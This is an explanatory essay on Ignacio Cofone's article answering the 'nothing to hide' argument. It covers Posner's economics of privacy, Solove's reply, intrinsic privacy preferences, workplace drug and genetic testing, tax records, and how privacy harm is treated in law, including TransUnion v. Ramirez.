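# Ignacio Cofone's "Nothing to Hide, but Something to Lose" and privacy harm without material damage

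## The "nothing to hide" argument and the article that answers it

*Nothing to hide, but something to lose* (2019) is an article by Ignacio Cofone, a legal scholar now at the University of Oxford, about the claim that only people with something to hide need privacy. Cofone takes the economic version of that claim and adds an intrinsic privacy preference, which is a wish for privacy for its own sake, apart from what others might do with the information. Cofone argues that the claim then fails on its own terms, and applies the argument to two policy debates, one over genetic information where employers provide health insurance and the other over the privacy of tax records. The *University of Toronto Law Journal* published the article online on 24 July 2019 and in print in volume 70, issue 1, pages 64 to 90.

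The article originally had two authors. Dissent (2019), in a post of the same title on the privacy site PogoWasRight.org, reproduced the abstract of a February 2019 preprint by Cofone and Adriana Robertson. For the published version, the issue's contents list in the University of Toronto law library's *Recent Tables of Contents* (2021) names only Cofone, and Oxford's repository record also has a single author entry. Neither record includes a reason for the change. In the abstract, "we construct a mathematical model" became "model", and the "formal concept" of intrinsic preferences became a "concept", but the argument and the two applications stayed the same.

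Both abstracts discuss preferences and the failure of the "nothing to hide" argument, but neither mentions legal harm. The claim that a loss of privacy can be a legal harm in itself comes mainly from Cofone's other works, including *Privacy Harms* (Cofone and Robertson, 2018).

### The popular argument

The nothing-to-hide argument is the claim that people who have done nothing wrong lose nothing when others learn about them. One of its best-known uses came from Eric Schmidt, then chief executive of Google. In a CNBC programme aired on 3 December 2009, the journalist Maria Bartiromo asked him whether people should treat Google as their most trusted friend. Schmidt answered that if there is something you want nobody to know, "maybe you shouldn't be doing it in the first place" (Boulton, 2009, *Google and the Schmidt-Schneier Privacy Duel*).

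Critics mostly quoted only that sentence. The EFF, a digital rights group, called the response "dangerous, dismissive". But in the fuller answer posted by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2009), Schmidt added that search engines keep their records for some time and that the authorities might obtain them under the Patriot Act, an American surveillance law. This sits awkwardly with his first point, since even someone with a clear conscience could take it as a reason to want more privacy. Schneier replied with a passage from 2006, in which he argued that privacy protects people from abuses by those in power, even when the people being watched are doing nothing wrong. Schmidt's position also shifted. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American government surveillance in 2013, Schmidt told the *Wall Street Journal*, as Privacy SOS's *How times have changed* noted, that "You have to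 take a strong position in favor of privacy."

The argument is much older than Google. The legal scholar Daniel Solove found it in Henry James's 1888 novel *The Reverberator*, where a character reasons that people who have done bad things ought to be ashamed, and that people who haven't need not fuss about others knowing. His *The Nothing-to-Hide Argument* (2011) also cites a slogan from the British government's campaign for street cameras, "If you've got nothing to hide, you've got nothing to fear." According to Higgins (2025), in *If I Have Nothing to Hide, I Have Nothing to Fear*, the claim is still used to justify monitoring programmes in the UK, the EU and the US.

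Schmidt gives no reason for inferring that people who want to keep something private have done something they shouldn't. Richard Posner had offered a reason three decades earlier.

### Posner's economic version

Posner was a law professor at the University of Chicago, and later a federal judge, who applied economics to most areas of law. *An Economic Theory of Privacy*, a short magazine version of his 1978 law review article, begins with two goods, privacy and prying. People will use resources to conceal facts about themselves, and others will use resources to discover those facts. An economist could treat both goods as things people simply enjoy, like turnips or beer. Posner doesn't, because he considers tastes "unanalyzable from an economic standpoint." He assumes instead that people want privacy only as a means to income or some broader kind of welfare, and leaves readers to judge whether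 this assumption captures enough of reality.

The division into good and bad traits comes from Cofone's retelling of the argument in *The Traditionalist Approach to Privacy*, the first chapter of *The Privacy Fallacy* (Cofone, 2023).

1. People have good or bad traits that matter to those who deal with them, such as employers and future spouses.
2. People with good traits gain by showing them, and people with bad traits gain by hiding them.
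3. So the people who conceal their traits are the ones with bad traits.
4. So privacy mainly helps people mislead others, at the expense of whoever hires or marries them.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, and an invented example shows that step's appeal. Suppose five applicants are worth 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 to an employer, who can't tell them apart and offers each the average, 30. The applicants worth 40 and 50 do better by proving their worth. The remaining three have an average of 20, so the one worth 30 speaks up. The last two have an average of 15, so the one worth 20 speaks up. Only the applicant worth 10 is still silent, and the employer can infer that applicant's worth from the silence. Economists call this process unraveling. The legal scholar Scott Peppet examines it in *Unraveling Privacy* (2011), which opens with a quotation to the effect that people will "voluntarily"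 surrender their privacy and so make legal protection futile. The example assumes that applicants lose nothing by proving their worth. If an applicant worth 30 loses something by letting the employer look, that applicant may stay silent along with the one worth 10.

Posner concludes that the law should generally not give people a property right in discreditable facts about themselves. He argues that people "sell" themselves as well as their goods, so protecting concealment would be like permitting fraud by a seller who misdescribes goods. His examples include a worker who hides a serious health problem from an employer and a man who hides his sterility from his fiancée.

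Posner's position is narrower than the slogan. He would protect trade secrets, because people need a return on producing valuable information. He would also protect private conversations, because people who expect eavesdroppers grow guarded and communicate less well. And he grants one exception to the idea that concealment is a means to something else. Most people dislike strangers seeing them naked, whether or not it would reveal anything discreditable, and the law can respect this reticence because it misleads nobody.

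Posner accepts one such preference, so he has to explain why there aren't many more, and his evidence is thin. He points out that some people love talking about themselves to strangers on aeroplanes and ski lifts, and turn reticent only with those who could use the information against them. But a talkative passenger still chooses what to tell. Posner also argues that people hide low incomes to protect their credit, and high ones to avoid tax collectors, kidnappers and relatives who want money. These explanations are plausible, but one can think up some advantage behind almost any act of concealment, so they can't show that people rarely want privacy for its own sake.

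### Solove's reply

The most influential legal answer to the nothing-to-hide argument rejects its picture of privacy. Solove's 2007 essay, *'I've Got Nothing to Hide' and Other Misunderstandings of Privacy*, is about government surveillance and data mining. In the version of the argument Solove attacks, there is no threat to privacy unless the government uncovers unlawful activity, which a person has no legitimate claim to keep private. Solove (2017) later recalled that news of illegal surveillance by the National Security Agency had come out shortly before the essay, and that a good part of the American public supported the agency.

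The usual reply is to name something that anybody would want to hide. Readers of Solove's blog suggested asking "So do you have curtains?" or demanding to see a year of credit card bills. Solove thinks this concedes too much, because it accepts that privacy is about hiding bad things. It also defeats only the crudest form of the argument. Solove calls a more careful form "formidable". It holds that the government isn't collecting naked photographs, that hardly anyone will look at what it does collect, and that the loss of privacy is therefore small compared with the benefit of preventing terrorism.

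Solove's answer is that "privacy" covers many different problems with no single element in common, and that concealment is involved in only some of them. The model is Franz Kafka's *The Trial*, whose hero faces a court that holds a file on him and won't let him see it. Nobody needs to discover a guilty secret for that to be a bad situation. The 2011 chapter, which expands on the essay, gives names to several such problems:

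- Aggregation: one purchase of a book about cancer and another of a wig reveal little separately, but together they suggest chemotherapy.
- Exclusion: people cannot see or correct the records that officials use to make decisions about them.
- Secondary use: an agency collects data for one purpose and later uses it for another, without consent.
- Distortion: a novelist who buys books on making methamphetamine, for the sake of a character, looks on paper like someone building a drug lab.

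Solove also distinguishes the claim that a surveillance programme causes no privacy problem from the argument that it does, but that its benefits outweigh the problem. The reply addresses the first claim, so someone could accept the whole reply and still support a particular programme after weighing its benefits against the privacy problem.

This affects Posner's argument less than one might expect, because Posner avoids defining privacy and analyses only "one aspect" of it, the withholding of information. An economist could agree that exclusion and secondary use are real problems, call them something other than concealment, and leave the four steps unchanged. Distortion is harder to dismiss, because the second step relies on the assumption that employers and officials interpret the facts correctly once they have them. The novelist has an innocent reason to hide the purchases, and an official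 who sees them ends up with a less accurate view of the novelist than before.

### Cofone's reply, from inside the economics

In the 2019 article, Cofone concedes more to Posner but still rejects his conclusion. He keeps the focus on concealing information, with people deciding what to reveal and others drawing inferences from what they see, but changes the assumption about what people want. Posner gave privacy only instrumental value, as a means to something else, such as keeping a job or avoiding fraud. Cofone assumes people can also have an intrinsic preference for privacy, valuing it for its own sake.

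A person might draw the curtains at dinner time for an instrumental reason, such as keeping burglars from noticing a new television, or because of an intrinsic preference for not eating in view of the street. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine a guarantee that nothing will ever come of being seen, which would remove the worry about burglars but not the dislike of being watched. Plenty of people have both reasons, and a neighbour can't tell from the closed curtains which reasons a person has, so the neighbour has much weaker grounds for suspicion than Posner's third step provides. In the 2023 chapter, Cofone makes the same point about employees who refuse a workplace drug test.

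People who have done nothing wrong can still have instrumental reasons to want privacy. Cofone gives the case of Carter Brown, who lost a job in Texas in 2018 after a coworker told management that Brown was trans. Posner came to accept something close to this in a later essay, *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law*, which distinguishes a "pure" interest in concealment from an instrumental one. He imagines a woman who learns that a stranger in a remote country saw secretly taken nude photographs of her before someone destroyed them. She has suffered no practical damage, but Posner counts her distress as a harm, while calling it irrational from an instrumental standpoint. If the stranger blackmails her, Posner adds, she has an instrumental reason to resist publication and still isn't trying to mislead anyone.

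Posner originally objected on methodological grounds that economists can't analyse a taste. But they can include one without explaining it, as they do with a taste for beer. The economist George Stigler, a contemporary of Posner's who also opposed most privacy regulation, wrote in 1980 that voluntary transactions supply the efficient amount of information "given the tastes of the parties for knowledge and privacy", a line Cofone (2026) quotes in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*. Cofone's addition therefore doesn't require leaving economics, though Cofone's later writing does move further from it. In the 2023 chapter, Cofone blames the nothing-to-hide argument on a mistaken equation of privacy with secrecy, which is close to what Solove had said, and rejects the neoclassical assumptions used in the 2019 article.

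Because the reply stays inside the framework, it depends on how many people have an intrinsic preference for privacy and how strong that preference is. If hardly anyone had one, or if everyone's were tiny, Posner's inference would largely hold. Lin (2021), in *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy*, combined an experiment with a statistical model to measure the two kinds of preference separately. The average intrinsic value was small, between $0.14 and $2.37 for each piece of demographic information, which gives Posner some support. But it varied a great deal from person to person, and people with the strongest preferences often valued their data at more than it was worth to the firm. Lin also found that the people who withheld data were often not the ones that a simple "low types are more willing to hide" argument would predict. Who withholds depends on how large each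 kind of preference is, and on whether the people who dislike being known are also the people with something to lose from it.

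## How a preference for privacy breaks the argument

Cofone weakens Posner's inference that people who stay silent are hiding bad facts. He argues that people with good facts may also stay silent because they prefer privacy. The clearest example is the workplace drug test, which he analyzes in the 2023 chapter.

### What an employer can learn from a refusal

Cofone suggests that some employers who ask for a urine sample don't care about recreational drug use itself but treat it, perhaps mistakenly, as a sign of poor health, rule-breaking or laziness. By Posner's reasoning, applicants who don't use drugs have every reason to take the test because they will pass, so the employer concludes that anyone who refuses is a user.

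But a sample can reveal facts that the employer didn't ask about. It can show which prescription drugs someone takes, or that someone takes methadone and is probably recovering from an addiction. It can also show what someone did over the weekend that had no effect on their work and, with additional tests, their sex assigned at birth. Cofone calls this bundled information, meaning facts that people can't disclose separately. Some applicants who would pass refuse the test because of what else it would reveal, while others take it and put up with the exposure. The employer doesn't know how much each person minds the exposure, so it can't tell which refusers use drugs.

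Suppose 20 of 100 applicants use drugs. If only those 20 refuse the test, every refuser is a user. If 30 of the 80 non-users also refuse because they value privacy, there are 50 refusers and only 40% of them are users. An employer who rejects all 50 loses 30 people who would have passed.

Refusal is still evidence of drug use. In the example, all of the users and 37.5% of the non-users refuse, so a refusal doubles the chance that an applicant uses drugs, from 20% to 40%. Cofone writes that one can't infer drug use from a refusal. That's true if it means that refusal doesn't prove drug use, but too strong if it means that refusal is no evidence. Refusal would be uninformative only if both groups refused equally often, and it would count in an applicant's favour if non-users refused more often than users.

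The number of non-users who refuse also depends on what they would lose by refusing. If the employer rejects everyone who refuses, few non-users will give up a job to avoid mild embarrassment, so most will take the test. The refusers will again be mostly users, and the employer's suspicion will look justified. The non-users still dislike the test, but their behaviour no longer shows it. Posner's inference therefore largely holds when the preference for privacy is weak. Even a weak preference refutes the popular slogan, though, because people with nothing to hide lose something when they comply.

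### Bundled facts without an intrinsic preference

Bundling can break the inference even if nobody values privacy for its own sake. One of Cofone's examples is April Cox, whom the staffing agency Randstad had identified as qualified for a job as a production labourer. Cofone writes that a drug test revealed the methadone she was taking, but according to HR Daily Advisor's *Employer Pays $50K for Refusing to Hire Worker in Methadone Treatment Program*, Cox told the agency about her treatment when it asked her for a urine sample. Randstad later paid $50,000 to settle a lawsuit over its alleged refusal to hire her.

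Carter Brown's dismissal didn't involve a drug test. In *Testimony of Carter Brown* (2019), he told a congressional subcommittee that he had earned three promotions in two years before a coworker outed him. He said that after losing the job, he had to cash out his retirement savings and his family lost its health insurance.

Both Cox and Brown had instrumental reasons for privacy, because the harm came from what employers did with the information. Brown also described months of invasive questions from colleagues about his body. That harm wasn't financial, but it too came from what people did after learning about him.

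A different drug test would separate such concerns from an intrinsic preference for privacy. If the laboratory had disregarded lawfully prescribed drugs, told the employer only "pass" or "fail", and destroyed the sample, Cox would have had much less to fear, but someone who simply dislikes giving urine to an employer would dislike it just as much. Some testing programmes already come close to this by having a doctor check positive results for a valid prescription before the employer hears of them.

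The law can also let an employer keep the information but restrict how the employer uses it. In April 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, settled a case against the tyre manufacturer Carlstar for $300,000. EEOC (2026) alleged that the company had denied opportunities to employees who lawfully took prescribed medicines, even after doctors had cleared them to work.

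*Separation Anxiety*, by the legal scholar James Cooper (2017), distinguishes intrinsic privacy from "strategic" privacy, the advantage someone gets by hiding facts relevant to a transaction. Cooper would address most instrumental concerns through antidiscrimination law, using it to decide which traits employers and insurers may consider, and keep privacy law for cases where intrinsic privacy is at stake. He accepts that health information often involves both kinds of privacy.

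Cooper also makes a good case for letting firms have information. A car insurer that can't check driving records has to charge everyone a price based on average risk. Some good drivers find this too expensive and leave, which raises the average risk, and eventually only the riskiest drivers remain. Concealment can also weaken people's incentives to change. A smoker who has to reveal the habit pays more for insurance, so has more reason to quit. These are losses to everyone, in addition to whatever concealment transfers from the firm to the person with the secret.

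For employment, at least, Cofone proposes letting applicants prove their merits in other ways, such as by giving references or working for a trial period. These alternatives would reduce the loss of privacy while still giving employers some evidence. He notes that three US states allow voluntary compliance with workplace drug testing. But how well the alternatives work depends on the job. A former manager can probably say whether someone turns up on time, but may not know whether a forklift driver will be sober, and a trial period might reveal the problem through an accident. People who use drugs would also tend to choose the alternatives, so choosing them would become weak evidence of drug use.

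### How strong the preference is

The best direct evidence on intrinsic preferences comes from Lin's experiment, which builds on a distinction that the economist Gary Becker drew in 1980. In Lin's model, a person shares a piece of data when

P > c + ΔT

Here P is the payment for sharing, c is how much the person dislikes sharing in itself, and ΔT is what the person expects to lose from how the firm treats them once it has the data. In the standard argument, c is zero for everyone. People then withhold data only because ΔT is large, so the firm can infer something about them when they do. If c varies between people, they could withhold data because either c or ΔT is large.

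Lin measured c by removing ΔT. Participants completed a market research survey that included questions about their income, their children and their plans to buy digital devices. They learned only afterwards that a fictional smartwatch company wanted their answers. They could choose which answers to share, and each one they shared improved their chances of winning a gift card. For one group, the reward didn't depend on what the answers revealed. In the other group, people earned more if the data showed that they were well off or likely to buy a device. Since the survey had already recorded the answers, Lin could see what people withheld, which a real company usually can't. The final sample had 2,583 people.

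With no payment and nothing at stake, only 29% of participants shared information about their children and 50% shared their gender. Payments worth about 33 cents per item raised sharing by roughly 20 percentage points. Lin estimates that the average participant would have wanted $1.87 to reveal their income, and the 2.5% with the strongest preferences at least $3.82. For a full demographic profile, the average was $10.34. Many people therefore seem to have an intrinsic preference for privacy, but most would give up this kind of privacy for a fairly small payment.

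The experiment also tested whether withholding data is a sign of having something to hide. The results for purchase plans fit the standard argument reasonably well. When the reward depended on the answers, the shared data overrepresented likely buyers, though the result fell just short of statistical significance. For income, Lin found no significant difference between the shared data and the full sample. Lin argues that richer participants gained more from disclosing their income but also had a stronger intrinsic wish to keep it private, so the two effects cancelled out. I put little weight on that explanation because Lin elsewhere describes people with strong intrinsic preferences for privacy as less wealthy.

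Lin then simulated a company that used people's refusals to help set prices. If preferences had been purely instrumental, the company could have targeted people effectively using the refusals alone. With both kinds of preference present, the refusals improved its targeting only slightly. This is good evidence for Cofone's claim about refusal, although it concerns demographic data and a company that participants had never heard of. People may feel much more strongly about giving an employer their urine or DNA.

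The size of the preference also depends on how researchers ask about it. In the 2026 article on the privacy paradox, Cofone describes an experiment in which people wanted more than five times as much money to let their information become public as they would pay to keep it private. Lin's figures measure what people would accept, so a study of what they would pay might have produced much smaller ones. Asking what people would accept treats the information as theirs to sell, while asking what they would pay treats privacy as something they have to buy. Posner originally asked which of these the law should assume.

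Other experiments that Cofone reviews found people unwilling to pay anything for privacy. According to the abstract, Cofone's own field experiment led him to attribute their seemingly inconsistent choices to uncertainty about risk. He doesn't conclude that they are indifferent. Uncertainty about risk is a mostly instrumental reason to take privacy seriously, since people who worry about risk are worrying about what might happen to them later.

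Some recent studies suggest that people care about who sees their data and what happens to it, though they don't separate a preference for privacy in itself from fear of the consequences of losing it. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) asked users to choose between hypothetical subscription plans. Users valued keeping human reviewers out of their conversations at $9.45 a month for non-sensitive tasks and $15.24 for highly sensitive ones. They valued keeping the conversations out of model training at only $2.42 and $4.35. Users might dislike the thought of a stranger reading their messages, or might fear that the stranger will leak them. *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data* also challenges models that treat privacy as only secrecy and freedom from observation.

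### Genetic information and health insurance

The first of the two policy debates in *Nothing to hide, but something to lose* is over genetic information. The standard argument is that employees with reassuring test results will show them and employees with worrying results will hide them, so an insurer should treat silence as a sign of risk. By this reasoning, a law that protects silence makes healthier people pay for sicker ones. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has similarly argued that broad claims to genetic privacy may disguise a more basic opposition to insurers pricing by health risk.

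The drug-test reasoning also applies to genetic testing. Someone with excellent results might refuse because they don't want their employer to have their genome. Genetic information is also heavily bundled, since a person's DNA reveals things about parents, siblings and children who never agreed to a test. An insurer that assumed everyone who refused had a disease would misjudge many of them.

The main federal law is the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, or GINA. Areheart and Roberts discuss its purpose in *GINA, Big Data, and the Future of Employee Privacy*, in the context of growing genetic knowledge and the American health insurance system. GINA bars health insurers from using genetic information, including family medical history, to decide eligibility or premiums. It also bars employers with at least 15 employees from using it in decisions such as hiring and firing. GINA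 doesn't cover life, disability or long-term care insurance.

GINA also generally forbids employers to ask for genetic information, a ban that is harder to justify on Posner's assumptions. If the ban on using the information worked perfectly, employees would have no instrumental reason to care whether their employer had it. One justification for the ban on asking is that it's hard to prove why a manager passed someone over for promotion. Another is that employees with an intrinsic preference for privacy may lose something as soon as their employer has the information.

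An exception for voluntary wellness programmes led to a dispute about what "voluntary" means. When the EEOC proposed allowing financial incentives, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics objected in its *Comments on Proposed Rule Amendments* that the incentive could reach 30% of the cost of a group health plan, a penalty that most families couldn't afford. A federal court later rejected the EEOC's final incentive rules, and the agency removed them from January 2019. A 2017 bill would have allowed penalties of up to 50% of the cost of employer-provided insurance, according to The Legal Genealogist's *The threat of H.R. 1313*. The bill never became law.

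In Lin's model, a penalty for refusing works like a larger payment for sharing. An employee who would need $500 to accept the loss of privacy will share to avoid a $2,000 penalty, and the programme may then count that employee as a volunteer. Those who still refuse all pay the same penalty, whether they have a serious genetic risk, distrust GINA's protections or care a great deal about privacy.

Cooper's concern about insurance remains. People who privately learn that they have a high risk may buy more cover and raise the price for everyone else. This problem is probably smaller in employer plans, which people mostly join because of their job, but it still has to be weighed against the preference for privacy.

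### Tax records

The article's other application is tax privacy. Conversable Economist (2025) notes that privacy can exist at different levels, distinguishing what the government knows from what everyone else knows. The US government needs information about people's incomes to tax them, but it doesn't have to publish that information.

Individual federal tax records have been confidential since the Tax Reform Act of 1976, except for certain official uses. Zhang (2025), in *Fiscal Citizenship and Taxpayer Privacy*, notes that Congress had opened them to the public during the Civil War and again in the 1920s and 1930s, when newspapers printed the incomes of the very rich. Finland, Norway and Sweden still make a good deal of individual tax information public.

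On the standard argument, honest taxpayers have little to fear from the publication of their returns, and the people who object most are likely to be evading tax or hiding money from someone. Overcoming Bias' *Publish Tax Returns* makes a broader economic case for openness, arguing that the simplest models of information usually favour it. It makes an exception for naked bodies, because many people highly value that kind of privacy and the information is usually worth much less to others. Under Cofone's assumption, we should also compare how much taxpayers value keeping their returns private with how much the information is worth to others.

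Unlike in the drug-test case, nobody can refuse when the government publishes every tax return, so there is no refusal to interpret. Intrinsic preferences for privacy matter here because publication harms taxpayers who hold them, whether they are honest or dishonest.

That cost could be small. As a rough illustration, if 150 million taxpayers each lost the $1.87 that Lin's average participant wanted for revealing their income, the total would be about $280 million. Unpaid federal taxes are hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so publication would have to recover less than a tenth of one percent of them to match that. But Lin's participants were sharing their income with one company, and they might have wanted far more to share it with their neighbours.

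Publishing people's tax information might also reduce compliance. According to a summary by the tax scholar Daniel Shaviro (2011), *In Defense of Individual Tax Privacy* (Blank, 2011) defends privacy because publication would make it easier to see how weak the tax authority's auditing is and how easily people can cheat. Shaviro notes that this defence doesn't depend on privacy being an important value. If better evidence showed that publication improved compliance, Blank's case would weaken, but the intrinsic harm of losing privacy would remain.

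Other tax scholars take a broader view of privacy. In *Tax Privacy?*, Thimmesch (2018) criticises earlier work for treating tax privacy as little more than a limited right to confidentiality. In *Privacy and Tax Information Collection*, Layser (2024) argues that policymakers should consider privacy alongside efficiency, equity and ease of administration.

The economists Joel Slemrod and Damián Vergara have since included privacy in a model of income tax. In the abstract reproduced in TaxProf Blog's *Slemrod & Vergara*, from March 2026, they assume that people dislike revealing both how well off they are and the details of how they earned their income. More detailed information makes tax easier to enforce but increases the loss of privacy, so the government must choose how much to collect. Under that model, the government would have some reason to collect less detail even if it never published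 a tax return.

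## When a loss of privacy counts as a harm

An intrinsic preference for privacy explains why people mind others knowing things about them, but a court must also decide how much privacy someone has lost and whether anyone should pay for it. In 2018, Cofone and Robertson proposed a way to measure the loss. Cofone's 2023 book, *The Privacy Fallacy*, proposes a test for when the loss is also a wrong.

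### Measuring the loss

Cofone and Robertson define a person's privacy as the uncertainty an observer still has about them. In their example, Ben is considering hiring Abby and wants to know how good an employee she would be. At first he can only assume that she resembles other workers. Then he learns where she went to college, how many jobs she has had in the past year, and whether she has a criminal record. Each fact narrows the range of plausible answers, which reduces Ben's uncertainty and Abby's privacy by the same amount.

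If the abilities of workers and the errors in the clues both follow a bell curve, Ben's uncertainty after N clues is

σ_N = √(σ₀²s² / (Nσ₀² + s²))

Here σ₀ is Ben's uncertainty before he has any clues, which is the spread of ability among workers. The noise in each clue is s, so a small s means an informative clue. σ_N is the standard deviation of Ben's updated beliefs, and Abby's privacy loss is how much it falls.

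Suppose σ₀ and s are both 3. Ben's uncertainty falls from 3 to 2.12 after one clue, 1.73 after two and 1.5 after three. Abby's privacy falls by 0.88 with the first clue but only 0.23 with the third. A more informative clue reduces her privacy more. If s were 1, a single clue would lower Ben's uncertainty to 0.95. Because the model treats privacy as a matter of degree, Cofone and Robertson use it to criticise the "third party doctrine", an American constitutional rule under which people lose protection for information once they voluntarily share it with anyone, such as a phone company.

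The formula doesn't depend on whether Abby minds losing privacy. Cofone and Robertson also assume that people like privacy and value each additional bit of it more when they have less. If people place no value on privacy at any level, the model reduces to Posner's. Later clues reveal less but take away privacy that Abby values more, so the tenth might bother her more or less than the first. In the example above, the third clue would hurt as much as the first only if privacy had become nearly four times as valuable to her by then.

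The measure is limited because it tracks how certain Ben is, even when he is wrong. The content of the clues changes his best guess about Abby, but σ_N depends only on how many clues he has and how noisy he thinks they are. Three misleading clues would cut his uncertainty to 1.5, just as three accurate ones would, so the measure counts a confident false belief as a loss of privacy.

Cofone and Robertson mostly avoid this problem by assuming that clues are right on average, and they treat false information as a matter of reputation. They discuss an allegation about the student days of David Cameron, the former British prime minister, that was so outlandish that it left people less sure about him than before. By their measure, Cameron gained privacy, even if the allegation was true. They respond to this odd result by saying that the damage was to his reputation.

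Cofone and Robertson divide the American privacy torts, or civil wrongs, into those that protect privacy and those that protect reputation. The first group covers intruding on someone's seclusion and publishing private facts, which make observers more certain about a person. The second covers portraying someone in a false light and using their image without permission, which mislead observers. A correction can repair a reputation but can't make people forget a true fact. Cofone and Robertson would therefore let plaintiffs win claims in the first group without proving any separate harm, but would ask for some sign of a damaged reputation in the second.

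### From loss to harm

The 2018 article moves quickly from loss to harm. Someone who covers their laptop's webcam would be worse off without the cover, and Cofone and Robertson consider this legally relevant. But a frustrated preference isn't by itself a legal injury. A shopkeeper who loses customers to a better shop next door is worse off but can't sue. Ben may learn a great deal about Abby by interviewing her, but he doesn't owe her damages even if she hates interviews.

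*The Privacy Fallacy* distinguishes privacy loss, privacy harm and consequential harm. *Privacy Loss and Harm in an Era of Inference* (Zeide, 2024) illustrates the distinction with Google getting better at estimating what someone would pay for a flight. That person has lost privacy, even if they never find out. On Cofone's definition, the loss becomes a privacy harm if someone imposes it without justification, for private gain, and in violation of the value society places on privacy. If an airline then used the estimate to charge the person more, the higher fare would be a consequential harm.

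To decide whether a loss of privacy is unjustified, a court would look at who was involved, what kind of information it was, and how they collected, processed or shared it. It would then ask whether the practice undermined the social values that privacy protects, including autonomy, trust, intimacy and democratic self-government. In *Pervasive Data Harms*, the book's sixth chapter, Cofone (2023) argues that courts can use such values to tell harmful losses from benign ones.

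Cofone calls the typical wrong "informational exploitation", in which a company profits from the information of people with much less power than it has and disregards their wellbeing. His example is the dating app Grindr, which shared users' sexual orientation and HIV status with third parties. A user who tells a doctor their HIV status also loses some privacy, but the doctor hasn't exploited them. Cofone compares privacy harm to battery, the tort of unwanted physical contact, which violates a person's autonomy whether or not it leaves an injury. On this view, Grindr wronged its users when it shared their information, before any employer or relative could act on it.

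The book keeps the 2019 article's ideas that privacy can matter apart from its consequences and that facts come bundled together. Bundling becomes a bigger problem with AI, because an AI system can infer facts that nobody disclosed, such as a health condition from someone's browsing and purchases. It does so partly by comparing that person with others, so one person's data can expose another. Cofone (2025), in *AI, Privacy, and the Politics of Accountability Part 1*, gives the example of Cambridge Analytica, a firm that used people's Facebook "likes" to infer their politics and target campaigns at them. The harm in such cases is partly collective, which the 2019 argument about individual preferences doesn't capture.

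The book also changes the role of preferences. In the 2019 article, the loss depends on how much a particular person minds being known, but under the book's test a court doesn't need to consider this. A Grindr user who doesn't care about the data sharing can still suffer privacy harm, while an applicant who detests ordinary job interviews suffers none. Preferences may help explain why a society values privacy, but they no longer settle individual cases. Lin's finding that the average preference is small therefore doesn't refute the legal claim, and showing that many people have an intrinsic preference wouldn't establish it.

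Cofone's distinction resembles an earlier one in Calo's *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm* (2011), which separates subjective harm, the discomfort of sensing unwanted observation, from objective harm, the coerced or unexpected use of information against someone. Objective harm is close to Cofone's consequential harm. But subjective harm requires the person to believe that someone is watching, while Cofone's privacy harm can happen to someone who never suspects it.

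Citron and Solove (2022), in an article also called *Privacy Harms*, sort the injuries by type. Their 2021 draft lists fourteen types, from physical and economic harm to thwarted expectations and loss of control. They also argue that courts often shouldn't require harm, because it's irrelevant when a lawsuit is meant to deter lawbreaking. Cofone keeps the harm requirement but changes what counts as harm.

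### What turned on the distinction in TransUnion

The American credit agency TransUnion checked consumers' names against a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other people considered threats. It compared only names, so it wrongly flagged thousands of people as "potential" matches. A car dealer saw the alert for one of them, Sergio Ramirez, and refused to sell him a car. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law that requires credit agencies to take reasonable care to be accurate.

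To sue in an American federal court, a plaintiff needs "standing", which requires a concrete injury. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that Congress can't create such an injury just by giving people a right to sue. The injury must have a close relationship to a harm that courts have traditionally recognised. As SCOTUSblog reported, 1,853 members of the class met this test because TransUnion had sent their credit reports to businesses. The other 6,332 had the same kind of alert in their files, but TransUnion hadn't sent their reports to anyone during the period at issue, so they couldn't sue for damages over the alerts. The majority compared them to someone whose enemy writes a defamatory letter and leaves it in a drawer.

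Justice Clarence Thomas's dissent in the TransUnion case described the misconduct as "exactly the sort of thing that has long merited legal redress" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion*). Solove and Citron, in *Standing and Privacy Harms*, object that the court misunderstood privacy harm and took over a decision that belongs to Congress. Cofone also disagrees with the majority's approach, and thinks courts should instead focus on the privacy harm itself.

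But *TransUnion* doesn't illustrate that point well. The majority didn't require a financial loss, since the 1,853 people only had to show that a business had received the false alert. The case also concerned false information, and Cofone and Robertson had classified *Spokeo v. Robins*, an earlier case about inaccurate profiles under the same law, as a reputation case. Under their 2018 approach, such cases require some sign of a damaged reputation. Nobody outside TransUnion had seen the alerts in the other 6,332 files, so that approach gives those people little help.

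A better example would be a company that secretly gathered accurate health records and shared them with nobody. The people in those records would still have lost privacy to the company. They might also have standing after *TransUnion*, because the majority included intrusion upon seclusion among the traditional harms, and that tort doesn't require publication.

Still, the standing requirement is a serious obstacle. *Privacy as Pretense* (Muhawe and Bashir, 2023) found that federal courts dismissed close to 60% of the privacy cases they heard between 2000 and 2020 because plaintiffs couldn't show the necessary injury. Hua (2026) notes that data privacy statutes have often created new and amorphous injuries, which are hard to match with historical ones. According to *No Harm, No Court* (2026), courts still dismiss claims from people who feel legitimately injured but can't show an actual loss.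 State courts generally don't have the same requirement, so some of these people can sue there instead.

*Privacy Standing*, a 2022 article Cofone wrote partly in response to *TransUnion*, proposes that federal judges ask whether the plaintiff lost privacy, whether the loss caused privacy harm as judged by values such as autonomy and dignity, and whether the common law or a statute treats that harm as a wrong. The last requirement is Cofone's clearest answer to the objection about frustrated preferences, because someone who merely dislikes being known would have no claim without a recognised legal wrong. According to a review in Jotwell, Cofone considers the combined test equivalent to a reasonable-person standard.

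### Liability in place of consent

Most privacy law relies on people agreeing to what companies do with their data. Cofone calls this consent an illusion. People click "I agree" without reading the terms, and even a careful reader can't predict what a company will infer by combining the data with other sources. Cofone argues that because judges struggle to recognise privacy harm after it has happened, it's unreasonable to expect users to predict it. In *Valuing Privacy Harms while Structuring Data Governance*, Pasquale (2024) criticises courts for dismissing privacy claims on the grounds that nobody can tell when or where someone will misuse the data. Pasquale argues that the same uncertainty means users couldn't have weighed the risks when they agreed.

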